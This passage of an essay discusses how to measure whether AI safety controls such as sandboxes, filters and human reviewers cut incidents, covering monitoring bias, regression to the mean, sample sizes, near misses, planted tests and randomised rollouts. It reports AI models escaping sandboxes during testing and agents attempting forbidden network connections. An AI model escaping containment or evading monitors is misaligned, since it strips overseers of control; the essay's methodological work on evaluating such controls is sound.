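Better monitoring finds more incidents. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, 27 of which the company had made public. If a new security control cut the true number from 80 to 40 and the company disclosed all 40, the public count would rise from 27 to 40, and the control would appear to have made things worse.

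Models also grow more capable between the two periods. A model that can find unknown flaws has more ways out of a sandbox than its predecessor, so the incident count might stay level even if the sandbox has improved. But a new model may also be better behaved because of its training, and a fall in incidents would then be wrongly credited to the sandbox. Separating the effects of the sandbox and training is especially hard at OpenAI, which changed its containment, monitoring, training and incident response after the July breach.

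Companies tend to add controls just after a cluster of incidents, as Amazon did with its 90-day rule, when the count would probably fall anyway. If incidents occur at random, averaging one a quarter, and a company adds a control after any quarter with three or more, those bad quarters will average 3.3 incidents and the quarters that follow will average one. The count falls by about 70% even if the control does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Leaving the bad quarter out of the baseline removes most of the problem, but it also excludes the incidents people remember most.

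### How many incidents a comparison needs

Suppose a control really halves the rate, and a developer compares two periods with equal exposure. About two-thirds of the incidents will fall in the first period and one-third in the second. If the control did nothing, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either. The developer therefore needs enough incidents to tell a share of one-third from a share of one-half:

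*N* = (1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔))² / (½ − ⅓)² ≈ 68

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a control with no effect would appear to have one, good or bad, in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the comparison would detect a real halving four times out of five. The square roots measure how much the split of incidents between the periods varies by chance.

If a developer has four incidents a year before the change and two a year after it, one year of data from each period gives six incidents. Reaching 68 takes about eleven years of data from each period. The table repeats the calculation for other effects and for a developer that counts 40 near misses a year.

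| True fall in the rate | Events needed in total | Years on each side, from 4 incidents a year | Years on each side, from 40 near misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 382 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 68 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 0.3 |

The last row is rough, because the formula is less accurate for small numbers. All the rows assume that incidents are independent. If incidents cluster enough that the variance of the count is three times its mean, a developer needs three times as many incidents, or about 200 to detect a halving. Grok's repeat incidents in 2025 are far too few to show whether xAI's measures changed the rate.

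### Near misses and blocked actions

Counting near misses can show a control's effect sooner only if the control reduces near misses and real incidents in the same proportion, which depends on where the control acts.

Suppose agents attempt 100 forbidden connections a year, of which a filter blocks 96 and 4 cause incidents. If better training halved the attempts, blocked attempts would fall to 48 and incidents to 2, so the number of blocked attempts would be a good guide to the change in incidents. If a better filter halved the incidents instead, blocked attempts would rise from 96 to 98. Anyone who counted blocked attempts as near misses would then conclude that the better filter had achieved nothing, or had done slight harm.

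Planted tests work better than incident counts for evaluating a filter or a human approver. If the share of planted violations that get through falls from 20% to 10%, about 200 tests under each arrangement are enough to detect the difference with the same power. As with planted faults in code review, the results may not hold for the violations agents actually attempt.

Near-miss counts depend on monitoring even more than incident counts do, because a near miss leaves no victim to report it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". A shared requirement could make near-miss counts more comparable between companies, provided it also specified what the monitors had to detect.

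The closest thing to a direct measurement is a single-author preprint from September 2026, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026). It found that dividing roles around an AI agent cut successful attacks on a benchmark from 98.3% to 7.7%, though much of the last step in that reduction came from the operating-system sandbox. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The benchmark gives the share of chosen attacks that succeed, whereas an incident rate also depends on how often agents attempt such attacks in real work.

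### A study that developers could run

A developer could introduce a control in some teams before others and draw lots for the order, much as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. With 12 research teams, two could start every two months until all had the control. During the rollout, the developer could compare teams with and without the control while they used models of the same generation. The random order would stop the teams with the worst recent records from always going first. All 12 teams would need the same monitoring before the study began, and whoever classified the events should not know which teams had the control.

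If the teams together had 40 near misses a year before the control, and the control halved that rate, the study would need at least two years and three months to record 68 near misses. Three developers of similar size could record that many in about nine months by pooling their results. Differences between teams and changes over time would increase both estimates.

Shared infrastructure makes it harder to compare teams. In July 2026, agents from separate runs used the same package store, so better isolation for one team's agents would also have protected the others, and a weakness in one team could have affected them all. To test a control on shared systems, a study would have to compare separate clusters or companies, and there are few of these. A developer also should not withhold a control it already believes will prevent serious harm. The design suits questions on which people disagree,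 such as whether a second reviewer is worth the delay for moderately risky changes. In that case, the company could randomise individual changes instead of teams and get results much sooner.

Outsiders could check such a study only if the developer published its definition of an incident before the study began. The developer would also have to publish when each team received the control, each group's monthly exposure, every incident and near miss, how each was found, and how many planted events the monitors caught. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators, who could use them to check how the developer had classified an event.

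Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest reporting figures on decisions, including how often someone challenged one, how often it changed as a result, and how long checking took. A developer could publish these figures straight away. They would show whether reviewers ever change a decision, which matters because a reviewer who never does can lower the incident rate only by deterrence.

Companies may object that publishing agent-hours would reveal the scale of their business. They could instead set the first month's agent-hours at 100 and report later months relative to that, since comparisons within one company require only the ratio. An independent evaluator could check the actual hours without publishing them.
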